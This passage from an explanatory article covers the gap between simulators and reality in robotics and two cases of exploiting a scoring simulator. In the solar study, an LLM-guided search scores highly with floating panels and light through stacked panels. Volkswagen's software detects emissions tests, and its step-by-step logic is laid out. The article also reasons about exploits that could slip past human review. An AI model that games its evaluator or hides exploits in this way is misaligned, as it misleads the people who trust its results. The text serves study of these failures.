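*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which such errors grow. The model bases each prediction on its own earlier predictions, so small mistakes accumulate. Training also changes the robot's behaviour, making it less like anything in the recordings. The researchers started many simulated trials shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors would build up by then. Partway through training, they recorded the improved control program and used the new data to retrain the video model.

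With these two remedies, average success in physical trials rose from 51 to 80 percent on one robot arm and from 16 to 29 percent on another, with 90 trials per arm. An earlier method without them reached 65 and 19 percent, but it also used a much smaller video model, so this comparison alone does not show how much the remedies contributed.

### How far the scores agree with reality

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures the gap directly, although it compares video models with a physics simulator instead of real robots. Across 24 combinations of task, difficulty and control program, a baseline video model misjudged the success rate by 12.9 percentage points on average. It overestimated success most for bad control programs. According to the fitted line, a program that succeeded 10 percent of the time would appear to succeed 18 percent of the time, while one that succeeded 80 percent of the time would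 appear to succeed about 82 percent of the time. An improved model reduced the average error to 7.1 points.

In comparisons with real robots, learned simulators have also been too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality, and both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were.

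Other results look much better. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates for six control programs had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But correlation measures whether the rates rise and fall together, so a model that overestimated every success rate by 10 points would still have a correlation of 1.

More importantly, this test gave the video model a starting image and a recorded series of movements, so the control programs could not react to the generated video or exploit it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a learned simulator adjusted to familiar control programs may misrank a program that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Searching for control programs inside the simulator tends to produce programs of this kind.

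### Penalising doubtful predictions

Raising the temperature adds randomness everywhere, including where the predictions are good. A more selective defence estimates which predictions are unreliable and makes the search rely on them less. *HaWMPO* (2026) does this for robots by giving generated trials a hallucination score and using it during training to limit the influence of misleading trials.

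A 2011 method called PILCO had already learned a model of a physical system together with estimates of the model's uncertainty. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such estimates helped somewhat but did not fully solve the problem. A penalty for uncertainty can discourage an exploit only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts with low uncertainty that a fireball will vanish, the penalty will not discourage the controller from making it vanish.

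## Robots designed in simulation and tested in the real world

Physical trials can show where a simulator is wrong, but they are slow and wear out the robot, so engineers can run only a few. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which uses about ten physical trials to estimate which designs a simulator models accurately, and then steers the search towards them.

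### A robot that walked a third of the predicted distance

The researchers used a four-legged robot built from a kit, with two motors in each leg. Every motor swung back and forth once a second, and gaits differed in only two numbers: the angle around which the motors swung and how far they swung, up to 75 degrees. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

They first evolved gaits in simulation alone and ran the best one on the robot. Over ten repetitions, the winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm in reality, with standard deviations of 55 mm and 425 mm respectively. Gaits with nearly the same simulated score therefore covered very different real distances.

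Mouret and colleagues blame the gap between simulation and reality on slipping feet, which the contact model did not reproduce accurately, and on unstable gaits. A robot that is always close to falling amplifies small errors, so its simulated and real movements soon diverge.

Because two numbers described each gait, the researchers could map the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot, which is more than 15 hours of walking, excluding pauses. The simulated map had four main peaks. The real map was noisier and seemed to have only one important peak, which partly overlapped one of the four. In one corner of the maps, gaits scored highly in the simulator and very badly on the robot.

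In the overlap, however, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, about as far as gaits tuned by hand. The simulator was good enough to find a working gait, but nothing restricted a search that used only simulated distance to gaits the simulator modeled accurately.

### Learning where the simulator is right

A transferability function gives each design a score for how well its simulation matches reality. Thousands of physical trials would be impractical for most robots, so Mouret and colleagues estimate this function from a few. Their procedure has six steps:

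1. Run a few gaits on the robot and record the path of its centre with motion-capture cameras.
2. Compare each path with the simulated path of the same gait. The sum of the squared distances between the two paths measures the mismatch.
3. Estimate the mismatch of untested gaits from tested gaits that resemble them in simulation. The comparison uses the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
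4. Search for gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a small estimated mismatch.
5. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the robot, and update the estimates.
6. At the end, discard gaits whose estimated mismatch exceeds a chosen limit, and keep the one with the longest simulated distance.

For the third step, the researchers used inverse distance weighting, an average in which closer examples count more. Suppose an untested gait is 1 unit away from a tested gait with a mismatch of 100 and 2 units away from another with a mismatch of 900. If the weights fall with the square of the distance, they are 1 and ¼, and the estimate is

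(1 × 100 + ¼ × 900) / (1 + ¼) = 260.

The fourth step's two goals, speed and accuracy, can conflict because the fastest simulated gaits often depend on unrealistic effects. The algorithm therefore favours gaits that no other gait beats in both speed and accuracy, and leaves the choice between the two goals until the end.

Recognising a bad simulation can be much easier than using the physical trials to predict real distance directly. Simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, for example, so a limit on height would exclude many bad predictions. A program that predicts how far any gait will carry a robot is itself a simulator, and ten trials are too few to learn the mechanics of walking.

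With a population of 40 gaits, 200 generations and about ten physical trials, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and reality. These gaits also went farther on the robot than those from any alternative the researchers tried. One alternative evolved gaits directly on the robot in 20 trials. Another took the best simulated gait and improved it on the robot in ten small steps, which helped significantly, but the gait still covered much less distance than the method's gaits. Two others used the physical trials to predict real distance, and their gaits did not do significantly better than those evolved directly on the robot.

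The resulting gait was good but not the best possible. The best gaits covered about 1,500 mm in simulation and about 1,500 mm in reality, and the method found neither. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) object that such methods limit the simulator to what it can already calculate accurately. If the simulator gets every good design wrong, a search that avoids its errors will have few designs left to choose from.

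The quadruped was also an easy case, with two numbers to adjust and many good solutions. Mouret and colleagues obtained similar results in a second experiment, with a robot navigating a T-shaped maze. Cully and Mouret later applied the approach to a six-legged robot in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2014). With a few dozen short physical trials, their algorithm learned gaits that took the robot to every point within its reach.

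### Noise as a defence

An older defence, adding random noise to the simulator, needs no physical trials during the search. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether such noise helps evolved controllers work on a real robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors.

Without noise, a simulated sensor always gives the same reading at the same distance from a wall, so a controller can time a turn by that exact reading. A real sensor's readings fluctuate, so the robot turns too early or too late. If the simulated readings fluctuate too, such a controller scores badly and evolution discards it.

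The researchers built their simulator from measurements of the Khepera robot's sensors and motors. They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and moving towards a lamp. The simulator had either no noise, the amount measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, 30 runs in all. The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the amount of noise, and it was very good when the noise was realistic. But the researchers judged the match by eye, and they noted that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

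More complex robots need more complex simulators, which can become so slow that they lose their advantage over physical trials. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed conditions he considered sufficient for controllers to transfer from simulation to reality, and a method for building simulators that meet them. The central idea is to add so much random variation to whatever the simulator models badly that no controller can exploit it. The engineer then has to model only the features the behaviour needs.

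To add noise to the inaccurate parts of a simulator, a designer must know which parts are inaccurate. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that Jakobi had some success with a six-legged robot, but they object that he gave no general method for choosing where to add noise or how much. They write that this choice is difficult for walking robots and can take many experiments, which the simulator was meant to avoid.

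### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization, the successor to Jakobi's method, varies the simulator's settings from one trial to the next. A robot's simulated mass might be 2 kg in one trial and 2.3 kg in another, with different friction and motor delays. Designers search for the controller with the best average score across these settings.

The two methods suit different errors. Noise that changes with every sensor reading largely averages out over a trial, whereas a wrong mass biases every movement in the same direction. *Physical AI* recommends keeping an object's mass fixed within a trial, changing sensor noise with every reading and letting the motors' response drift slowly, as it does with heat and wear. Related settings, such as a material's appearance and its friction, also need to vary together.

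Domain randomization can work well if the simulator's error is a wrong parameter value and the true value lies within the range of variation. Even then, it helps little if the program almost never draws values near the true one. Very wide ranges also tend to produce overcautious controllers.

OpenAI automated part of the choice when it trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Its program widened each range whenever the controller performed well enough within the current one. In ten trials, the hand succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 face rotations and twice on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. The cube contained sensors, and a conventional program worked out the rotations, so the learned controller only had to carry them out.

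### Why the best average is too optimistic

A program can try only a limited number of simulator settings, so the search may choose a controller that happens to suit the ones it drew. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate of the controller's performance the simulation optimization bias. It is a form of the optimizer's curse in which the errors come from the random choice of simulators.

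Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of controller θ in a simulator with settings ξ. The engineer wants a high value of J(θ), the expected score over all the settings that could be drawn. The search instead sees the average over n sampled simulators,

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

For any one controller chosen in advance, this average is unbiased, so its expected value is J(θ). But the search picks the controller with the highest average. Whatever settings the program draws, the highest average is at least as large as the average of any particular controller θ:

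max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ).

Taking the expected value of both sides gives

E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ).

This holds for every controller, including the one that is truly best, so

E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ max J.

The bias is the left side minus the right side. Muratore and colleagues describe it as always positive, but it can be zero, for instance if the same controller is best under all settings.

Adding simulators cannot increase the bias, as the step from two to three shows. A controller's average score over three simulators equals the average of its scores on the three possible pairs. A search over all three must use one controller for every pair, and choosing a separate controller for each pair would do at least as well. The best score on three simulators is therefore no higher than the average of the best scores on the pairs. Each pair is itself a random sample of two, so the expected best score for three cannot exceed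 that for two. The same argument works for any n and n + 1.

Suppose a simulated floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Controller A scores 10 on a slippery floor and 0 on a rough one, and controller B does the reverse. Controller C scores 8 on both, so it is the best on average.

| Simulators sampled | Expected best score in simulation | Bias | Expected true score of the chosen controller |
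|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 0.25 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 8.06 | 0.06 | 7.8 |

With one simulator, the search always picks A or B, whichever suits the sampled floor. With eight, it usually picks C, because the sample nearly always includes enough of both floors.

The bias compares the sampled simulators with all the simulators the program could have drawn, not with the real robot. If the real floor is a deep carpet, C may fail even with a million samples and no bias.

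### Tests on two real machines

Muratore and colleagues used this result to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm trains a candidate controller on one set of random simulators, then trains several reference controllers on new sets. It compares the candidate's performance with each reference's on the simulators where that reference trained. This gives the references an advantage, so if they are close to optimal, the difference in performance overestimates on average how far the candidate falls short of the best controller. If the difference is too large, the algorithm starts again with more simulators.

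The controllers were tested on two machines without further training. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Each controller had 40 trials on the Ball-Balancer and 10 on the Cart-Pole.

Controllers trained with only the manufacturer's values had solved both tasks in simulation. On the physical machines, they succeeded in two trials on the Ball-Balancer and in none on the Cart-Pole. Controllers trained on varied simulators worked in most cases, both with the new algorithm and with an earlier method, EPOpt. The trials are good evidence that training on varied simulators helps, but they show less about whether estimating the bias does.

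All the controllers had a larger reality gap on the Cart-Pole. The researchers suspected that this was caused by effects between the rail and the cart's heavily worn plastic gear. Their simulator did not include these effects, so varying its settings could not prepare a controller for them.

### Measuring the gap for a robot arm

Engineers usually pick the ranges for domain randomization by hand, but measurements can show which settings need attention. Collins, Howard and Leitner compared a real six-jointed Kinova arm with simulations of it. They tracked markers on the real arm to within a millimetre using 24 cameras, repeated each movement 20 times, and mostly left the simulators at their default settings.

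Several simulators reproduced the arm's free movements well, although no simulated arm stopped exactly where the real one did after a simple rotation. In one physics engine, the simulated arm was unstable, apparently because its parts collided with each other. After another test, in which the arm pushed a plastic cube across a table, Collins and colleagues conclude that simulators can model how an arm moves, but that simulating its interactions with objects remains an unsolved problem.

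A follow-up paper, *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (Collins, Brown and colleagues, 2020), measures how much tuning a simulator's settings helps. The researchers had recordings of ten tasks, eight of which involved pushing or rolling an object. They used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust 31 settings in each of five physics engines so that the simulated movements would better match the recordings. For each task, the smallest error after tuning was 14 to 91 percent lower than the smallest error with default settings. Friction on the objects, the simulator's time step and the maximum speed of the joints mattered most.

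Part of this improvement may come from settings that suit only one task. With default settings, the best engine had a total error of 2.30 over the ten tasks. Tuning one group of settings for all ten reduced the total only to 1.74. The best results from tuning each task separately add up to 0.62, though these come from several engines. If tuning had just recovered the true friction and masses, one group of settings should have worked almost as well as separate ones. The tuned values probably compensated for different missing physics in different tasks, although the combined search was also harder and may have missed better settings.

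The researchers also measured the improvement on the same recordings they had used for tuning, whereas *Physical AI* advises engineers to reserve some real trials solely for checking.

### How well transfer works in 2026

*Physical AI* reports that walking controllers trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots. These simulators use varied physics and motor models learned from real data. Handling objects is harder and typically requires some real training data as well, because contact, deformation and the camera's view all differ from the simulation.

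Better images have reduced the visual part of the gap. A system called SplatSim renders simulated scenes from scans of real ones. Controllers trained only on its images succeeded in 86.25 percent of trials on a real robot, compared with 97.5 percent for controllers trained on real data.

Training a controller on varied simulated scenes can work better than training it on an exact copy of the real one. In one experiment, controllers trained on a single faithful model of a real scene succeeded in that scene 25 percent of the time, while those trained on a range of similar scenes, with different objects and arrangements, succeeded 90 percent of the time.

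AI systems now also build simulators. In the Agentic RSR project, an AI coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene in MuJoCo, then wrote a control program and tested it there. Of 18 tasks on two robot arms, ten succeeded in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on the real robots. The other two were false passes. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how often such an agent produces false passes.

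"Zero-shot" transfer from simulation usually means only that the controller had no further training on the real robot. The engineers may still have used real trials to measure friction, reconstruct the scene or choose among several trained controllers.

Physical trials can also be used to correct simulated scores. SureSim, a statistical method, estimates the simulator's bias from trials run both in simulation and on hardware, then corrects the results of a much larger number of simulated trials. It estimates a success rate about as precisely as hardware testing alone, with 20 to 25 percent fewer physical trials. The correction applies only to the controllers and conditions that the researchers compared.

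### Errors that nobody varied or measured

Domain randomization protects against a wrong friction coefficient only if the designer varies friction over a range that includes the real value. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. They knew of no way to estimate how well a controller would transfer if the real conditions came from an unknown distribution.

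Missing physics is a more serious problem. *Physical AI* points out that no choice of settings can repair a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable or the softness of a gripper's pad. It gives the example of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the drawers keep getting stuck, but the simulated drawer opens easily. Engineers don't discover that their model lacks a soft-close mechanism and a catch until they pull the real drawers with a force-sensing gripper. Varying the simulated drawer's friction and mass would not have added either part. Applying random forces to the drawer might have helped, but someone would first have had to suspect that something was missing.

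The transferability approach can detect missing physics that nobody has identified, because all of it affects the real robot. But it detects only differences in what the researchers measure. Mouret and colleagues compared the paths of the robot's centre, so a gait that overheated the motors while following the predicted path would have counted as a perfect match. The estimates also depend on the assumption that gaits that behave similarly in simulation have similar errors. About ten trials can easily miss a small group of designs for which this is false, and a designer that deliberately searched for such a group would be a harder test than any of these experiments.

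## An AI coding system that exploited a solar-panel simulator

The evolutionary algorithms behind Thompson's circuit and Sims's creatures changed their designs at random, whereas a language model can rewrite a design with some knowledge of what it is for. In May 2026, the Google researchers Brenner, Dorfman and Platt reported in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* that they had used a language model to design solar collectors. The first high-scoring designs had panels that floated in the air, and later ones let sunlight pass through solid material.

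### The solar simulator

A solar panel lying flat misses much of the morning and evening sun. At 7 a.m. on midsummer's day in Boston, it catches only about a third of the light it would catch facing the sun. Upright surfaces do better at those hours. In *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions*, Bernardi, Ferralis and colleagues (2011) built an open-topped cube about 35 mm wide, with solar cells on the inside and outside. On a June day it produced 2.25 watt-hours (Wh), compared with 1.22 Wh for a flat panel covering the same base. Their simulator predicted 2.27 Wh for the cube and 1.01 Wh for the flat panel.

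Brenner and colleagues gave this paper to Antigravity, Google's AI coding agent, and asked it to reproduce the results. The agent found the original code online and got it working. It also found several small errors, including a reflection calculated with the wrong refractive index, which the researchers corrected.

A design in this simulator is a list of triangular panels. For every six minutes of daylight on 21 June 2011, the program takes these steps:

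1. It calculates the direction of the sun.
2. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a straight line, or ray, from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow.
3. It calculates how much light each sunlit cell absorbs and how much it reflects. Even when the sun is directly in front of a panel, the cover reflects about 14 percent.
4. It follows the reflected light to the next panel and adds what that panel absorbs. It ignores any further reflections.

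An unshaded area A produces the power

P = 0.12 × I × A × cos θ × T(θ),

where I is the strength of the sunlight, θ is the angle between the sun and the direction the panel faces, and T is the fraction of light that passes through the cover. The cells convert 12 percent of that light into electricity. Adding up the power over the day gives the design's score.

The simulator leaves out gravity, clouds, the thickness of the panels and electrical losses between them. Brenner and colleagues describe a box 20 metres wide, but their energy figures, in thousandths of a watt-hour (mWh), match a cube 35 mm wide.

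### How the language model searched

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced the search program, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model receives an existing program and its score and writes a new version that might score higher. ERA runs the new program, records its score and adds it to a tree of candidates. In the solar study, each program produced a list of triangles.

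To choose the next program to rewrite, ERA calculates the following sum for every candidate and takes the highest:

r + (c / n) × √N / (1 + v).

Here r increases with the candidate's rank among all n candidates, v is one plus the number of its descendants, and N is the total of v over the whole tree. The constant c sets how much the search explores; Aygün and colleagues found that 1 worked well. The second term is larger for candidates with few descendants, so ERA can return to an old design when the current one stops improving. But a program that exploits the simulator gets a high r, so the model rewrites it repeatedly.

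Each rewrite can change the whole structure, so the search needs few trials. One of the solar searches tested 200 candidates, while a single run of Sims's algorithm could test 30,000.

### Panels without supports

The first search found designs that seemed about four times as efficient as a flat plate. Some of their panels hung in the air unsupported, and sunlight passed underneath to reach other surfaces.

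Brenner and colleagues say that these designs violate the laws of physics, but the optics of a floating panel may still be right. A panel held up by thin wires would catch roughly the light that an accurate simulator predicts. The simulator had no gravity, and the scoring did not require panels to be supported.

Floating alone probably cannot explain the fourfold gain, because a structure cannot absorb more direct sunlight than enters the space around it. Suppose an arrow of length 1 points at the sun, and u, e and n are the lengths of its vertical, east–west and north–south parts. A flat panel of side s intercepts the light crossing an area s²u, while a cube of side s intercepts

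s² × (u + e + n).

By the simulator's formula for sunlight, the cube receives about 2.2 times as much light as the flat panel over the day. If it absorbed all of this light, it would produce about 2,600 mWh, or 2.6 times the flat panel's output. A structure within the cube that scored four times as much would have to absorb light that never entered the cube.

The extra energy may have come from panels outside the permitted box, where they could avoid shadows. Brenner and colleagues mention this as another exploit and warn in their printed prompt that any point outside the box will reduce the score to zero. The simulator may also have counted some light more than once.

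Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts with the triangles that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any triangle that shares a corner with one already included. If any triangles are left out, the design receives a large penalty. The program first rounds the coordinates so that corners with tiny numerical differences count as the same point.

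This catches floating panels but does not test strength. A heavy roof that touches a wall at only one corner would pass, as would one joined to the ground by a sliver too thin to support it.

### Light through solid panels

With the check in place, the search found high-scoring designs made of slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of each other. In a real stack, the upper panels would shade the lower ones. The simulator's shadow test missed the material in between, so the same sunlight could reach several panels.

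Brenner and colleagues blame rounding in the shadow test but do not show the code. A common rule in ray tracing would have this effect. Because computers round numbers, a ray that starts on a panel can appear to hit the same panel. Programmers often prevent this by ignoring any hit within a tiny distance of the starting point. The program then also ignores a second panel within that distance, which therefore casts no shadow on the first.

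Under such a rule, three flat panels stacked closely enough would each receive full sunlight in the simulator and together score 3 × 1,012 ≈ 3,037 mWh. That is far more than the 2,011.8 mWh scored by the best design with the same panel area that the researchers later accepted.

Designs that use slivers of panel could exploit a different weakness. The simulator traces only one ray from each cell, so a sliver narrower than the distance between rays can fall between them and collect light without shading anything. Like the integration errors that Sims's swimmers exploited, this kind of error comes from replacing something continuous with separate steps or points.

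*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports similar behaviour in AlphaEvolve, another Google system in which a language model rewrites programs. Some problems required a quantity to be positive everywhere, but the checking program tested it only at separate points. The search found solutions that exploited this difference.

Brenner and colleagues say little about how they repaired the shadow problem. Their conclusion mentions "overlap penalties" but not how close two panels had to be to incur one. In their own searches, Bernardi and colleagues had tested candidates with 100 points per triangle, then re-examined the best ones with 10,000 as a precaution. This should expose slivers that fall between rays, but if the program ignores every hit within a fixed distance, tracing more rays would not expose stacked panels.

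### A gain of 2.9 percent

After the repairs, the researchers ran searches with three different limits on panel area.

| Design | Limit on panel area | Energy in one day | Compared with flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 × base | 1,012.3 mWh | 1.00 |
| High Table | 3 × base | 2,011.8 mWh | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people | 5 × base | 2,265.3 mWh | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | 5 × base | 2,330.5 mWh | 2.30 |
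| Tilted Waffle | 20 × base | 2,314.1 mWh | 2.29 |

The High Table has a flat roof and two upright walls, which face east and west. It produces 89 percent of the open cube's energy with 40 percent less panel area, counting each wall of the cube once. The physical cube needed nine cells for its five faces because its walls had cells on both sides. The cavity is open to the south and has an upright divider down the middle.

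With the same limit on area, the cavity beats the open cube by 65 mWh, or 2.9 percent. Little improvement was possible because any direct ray that enters the open cube's volume already hits one of its walls or its floor. A design can do better only by losing less light to reflection, and even a perfect one could not exceed about 2,600 mWh.

The gain is also smaller than the simulator's usual error. Bernardi and colleagues write that differences of 5 to 15 percent between simulation and experiment are not uncommon, and that the close match for their cube came from errors that happened to cancel. They suspected that the simulator underestimated the flat panel's output because it did not fully account for light scattered by the sky. The cube's measured advantage over the flat panel was therefore 1.8, not the simulated 2.2. Errors that affect the cavity and the cube equally would not change which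 is better, but the two have different shadows and reflections, so their errors could differ enough to reverse the ranking.

The Tilted Waffle, a grid of upright and slanted panels, scored lower than the cavity even though its limit, 20 times the base, was much larger. Brenner and colleagues suggest that crowded panels shade each other too much. That may be true of this design, but the larger limit also permits the cavity, so the search failed to find the best design allowed.

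### What the repair loop could miss

The researchers repeatedly ran a search, had Antigravity and a human expert examine the results, and then patched the simulator or the score. This worked for floating panels and microscopic slivers, which look wrong in a drawing and had suspiciously high scores.

A less conspicuous exploit would need connected panels of ordinary size, inside the box, and a score below 2,600 mWh. An error in the shadow test that added 3 percent to such a design's score would account for the cavity's entire advantage, and nobody could see the error in a drawing. Repeated patching might favour such exploits, because each patch removes the ones that the examiners recognise. The next search can then score highly only with good designs or with exploits that the examiners missed.

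The Tilted Waffle passed the checks but might still perform poorly if built. Its partitions are about 1.75 mm apart, and the simulated panels have no thickness. The cells in the physical cube had a protective layer of epoxy 1 mm thick, so a waffle of the same size made from them would have little or no room for light. A larger version would have enough room, but some of its partitions would still tilt south by 19 degrees. That tilt matches the angle of the noon sun on the one day the researchers simulated, but in December, Boston's noon sun is about 66 degrees from vertical.

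Brenner and colleagues do not report building any of the new designs. Google's announcement, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* by Dorfman and Brenner (2026), says the search produced a fan of 500 triangles and calls it a potential design for a future device. The paper by Brenner and colleagues does not describe this fan.

A second ray tracer, written independently and without the same rounding rule, would be a good first test of the cavity. A physical test would also be feasible. Bernardi and colleagues mounted commercial solar cells on 3D-printed frames and measured up to four structures side by side so that all had the same weather. But to confirm a 2.9 percent advantage, experimenters would have to match the cells and their alignment very closely.

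### What the model knew about the simulator

The printed prompt specified how to write the list of triangles and where they had to lie. ERA normally also gives the language model the earlier program's score and output logs. Brenner and colleagues do not say whether the model was given the simulator's code. Its training data may have covered typical weaknesses of ray tracers anyway, since programmers discuss them widely and the original solar code is public.

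The model could therefore have predicted that a very thin gap would defeat the shadow test. It could also have tried closely spaced panels for some other reason, and the search then kept them because they scored well. The paper says that the optimizer "discovered" the weakness, which fits both explanations. The prompt asked for triangles in a box and did not mention supports, so the model may have produced floating panels without knowingly exploiting anything.

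The programs might help settle the question. A comment about the shadow test next to the code that sets the gap would suggest understanding, while ordinary search would be more likely if the gap shrank by trial and error over many versions. A more direct test would be to run the search with and without access to the simulator's code. Brenner and colleagues do not publish the programs that exploited the simulator or any record of the model's reasoning, though researchers have such records for some other AI agents. They also do not report any intent to deceive.

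## Volkswagen's cars that recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected the official emissions test and ran the emission controls at full strength only during it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form in hot engines and contribute to smog. The cars' designers knowingly exploited the test, whereas Brenner and colleagues leave open whether the language model understood the solar simulator it exploited.

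### A drive on rollers

Regulators cannot measure every car's emissions on the road, so they test a sample on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed profile, a fixed schedule of speeds for each second of the test, while instruments measure the exhaust. The rig is a physical simulator because the engine and exhaust are real, but the rollers and speed profile simulate the journey.

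The main American profile, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h. It imitates city driving with frequent stops. The conditions are standardised and public so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly. In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues pointed out in *How They Did It* that manufacturers therefore also know exactly when their cars need to be clean.

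The test differs from a real drive in ways that a car's own sensors can detect. On the rollers, the driver doesn't need to steer and the car never climbs a hill. The laboratory is between 20 and 30 °C and the air conditioning is off. The EPA has added other tests, but these also follow fixed profiles. They include the US06, which has faster driving and harder acceleration, and the SC03, which has the air conditioning on in hot conditions.

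### Three cars on the road in California

The measurements that exposed Volkswagen came from a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the permitted NOx on certain roads.

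*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of testing three cars, called A, B and C, with portable instruments on board. (The lead author is Gregory Thompson, not the Adrian Thompson who evolved the tone detector.) The team rented two of the cars and borrowed the third from a private owner. Cars A and B had the same 2-litre engine but different NOx controls. Car A had a trap that stores NOx, and the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear it. Cars B and C injected urea into the exhaust, which converts NOx into harmless gases. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters, A and B, as Volkswagens.

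Each figure in the table is a car's average NOx emissions on a route divided by the American limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre. A dash means the car did not drive that route.

| Route | Length | Average speed | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 70 km | 78 km/h | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 26 km | 24 km/h | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Suburbs and mountain road | 59 km | 52 km/h | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
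| City, San Diego | 21 km | 27 km/h | 34 | 16 | – |
| City, San Francisco | 27 km | 25 km/h | – | 19 | 1.2 |

The speeds are for typical weekday traffic, outside the rush hour on the motorway. Thompson and colleagues give a range, including variation between drives, of 15 to 35 times the limit for car A and 5 to 20 times for car B. Car B also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

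Cars A and B were also tested at the vehicle laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator. On the FTP-75, car A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and car B 0.016, so both passed easily.

The Los Angeles city route is nearly the same route that engineers used to develop the original version of the test. Yet on those streets, car A emitted about 45 times as much NOx as on the rollers, and car B about 50 times as much. Slower traffic and the weight of the instruments may explain a little of the difference. But the FTP-75 includes a cold start, while the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have reduced emissions.

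The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating. They found no fault codes in the cars' computers, and took the good results on the rollers as further confirmation that the cars were working as intended. Their possible explanations for car B included a catalyst that was too small and a setting that saved urea. The road measurements showed that the test was a poor guide to these cars' emissions on the road, but did not explain the difference.

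### Volkswagen's admission

CARB and EPA investigated and made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, which it intended to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports.

On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. It alleged that software in the cars was a "defeat device", the legal term for a device that makes emission controls less effective in normal use. According to the notice, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

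EPA then told manufacturers that it would add checks to find defeat devices, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) describes. On 2 November, CARB and EPA alleged that 3-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016 also had defeat devices. Later that month, Volkswagen and Audi officials told the regulators that the problem extended to all 3-litre diesels back to 2009, according to CARB.

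### How the software ruled out a test

Contag and colleagues reconstructed the detection method from the engine software and from technical documents that circulated among car-tuning enthusiasts. The software runs on the engine control unit, a computer that reads the car's sensors and controls fuel injection and exhaust treatment. Bosch made the unit and wrote its code, which carmakers adapted to each model by setting constants in it. The test detector appears in the documents as the "acoustic condition".

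It worked roughly as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The limits were so wide that almost any start met them, and the software then selected test mode.
2. It tracked the distance driven and the time since the car first exceeded a certain speed.
3. For each official test in its memory, it looked up the shortest and longest distance that a car following that test could have covered by that time.
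4. If the actual distance was outside this range, even once, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive.
5. When it had ruled out every stored test, it switched to road mode.

A driver who covers 20 km on a motorway in ten minutes, for example, has already gone farther than the whole FTP-75. Simpler conditions could also end test mode, such as the engine completing a set number of revolutions.

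A human driver cannot match the prescribed speeds exactly, but small errors largely cancel out in the total distance. This makes distance a convenient measure, because the range of accepted distances can be narrow without excluding a genuine test.

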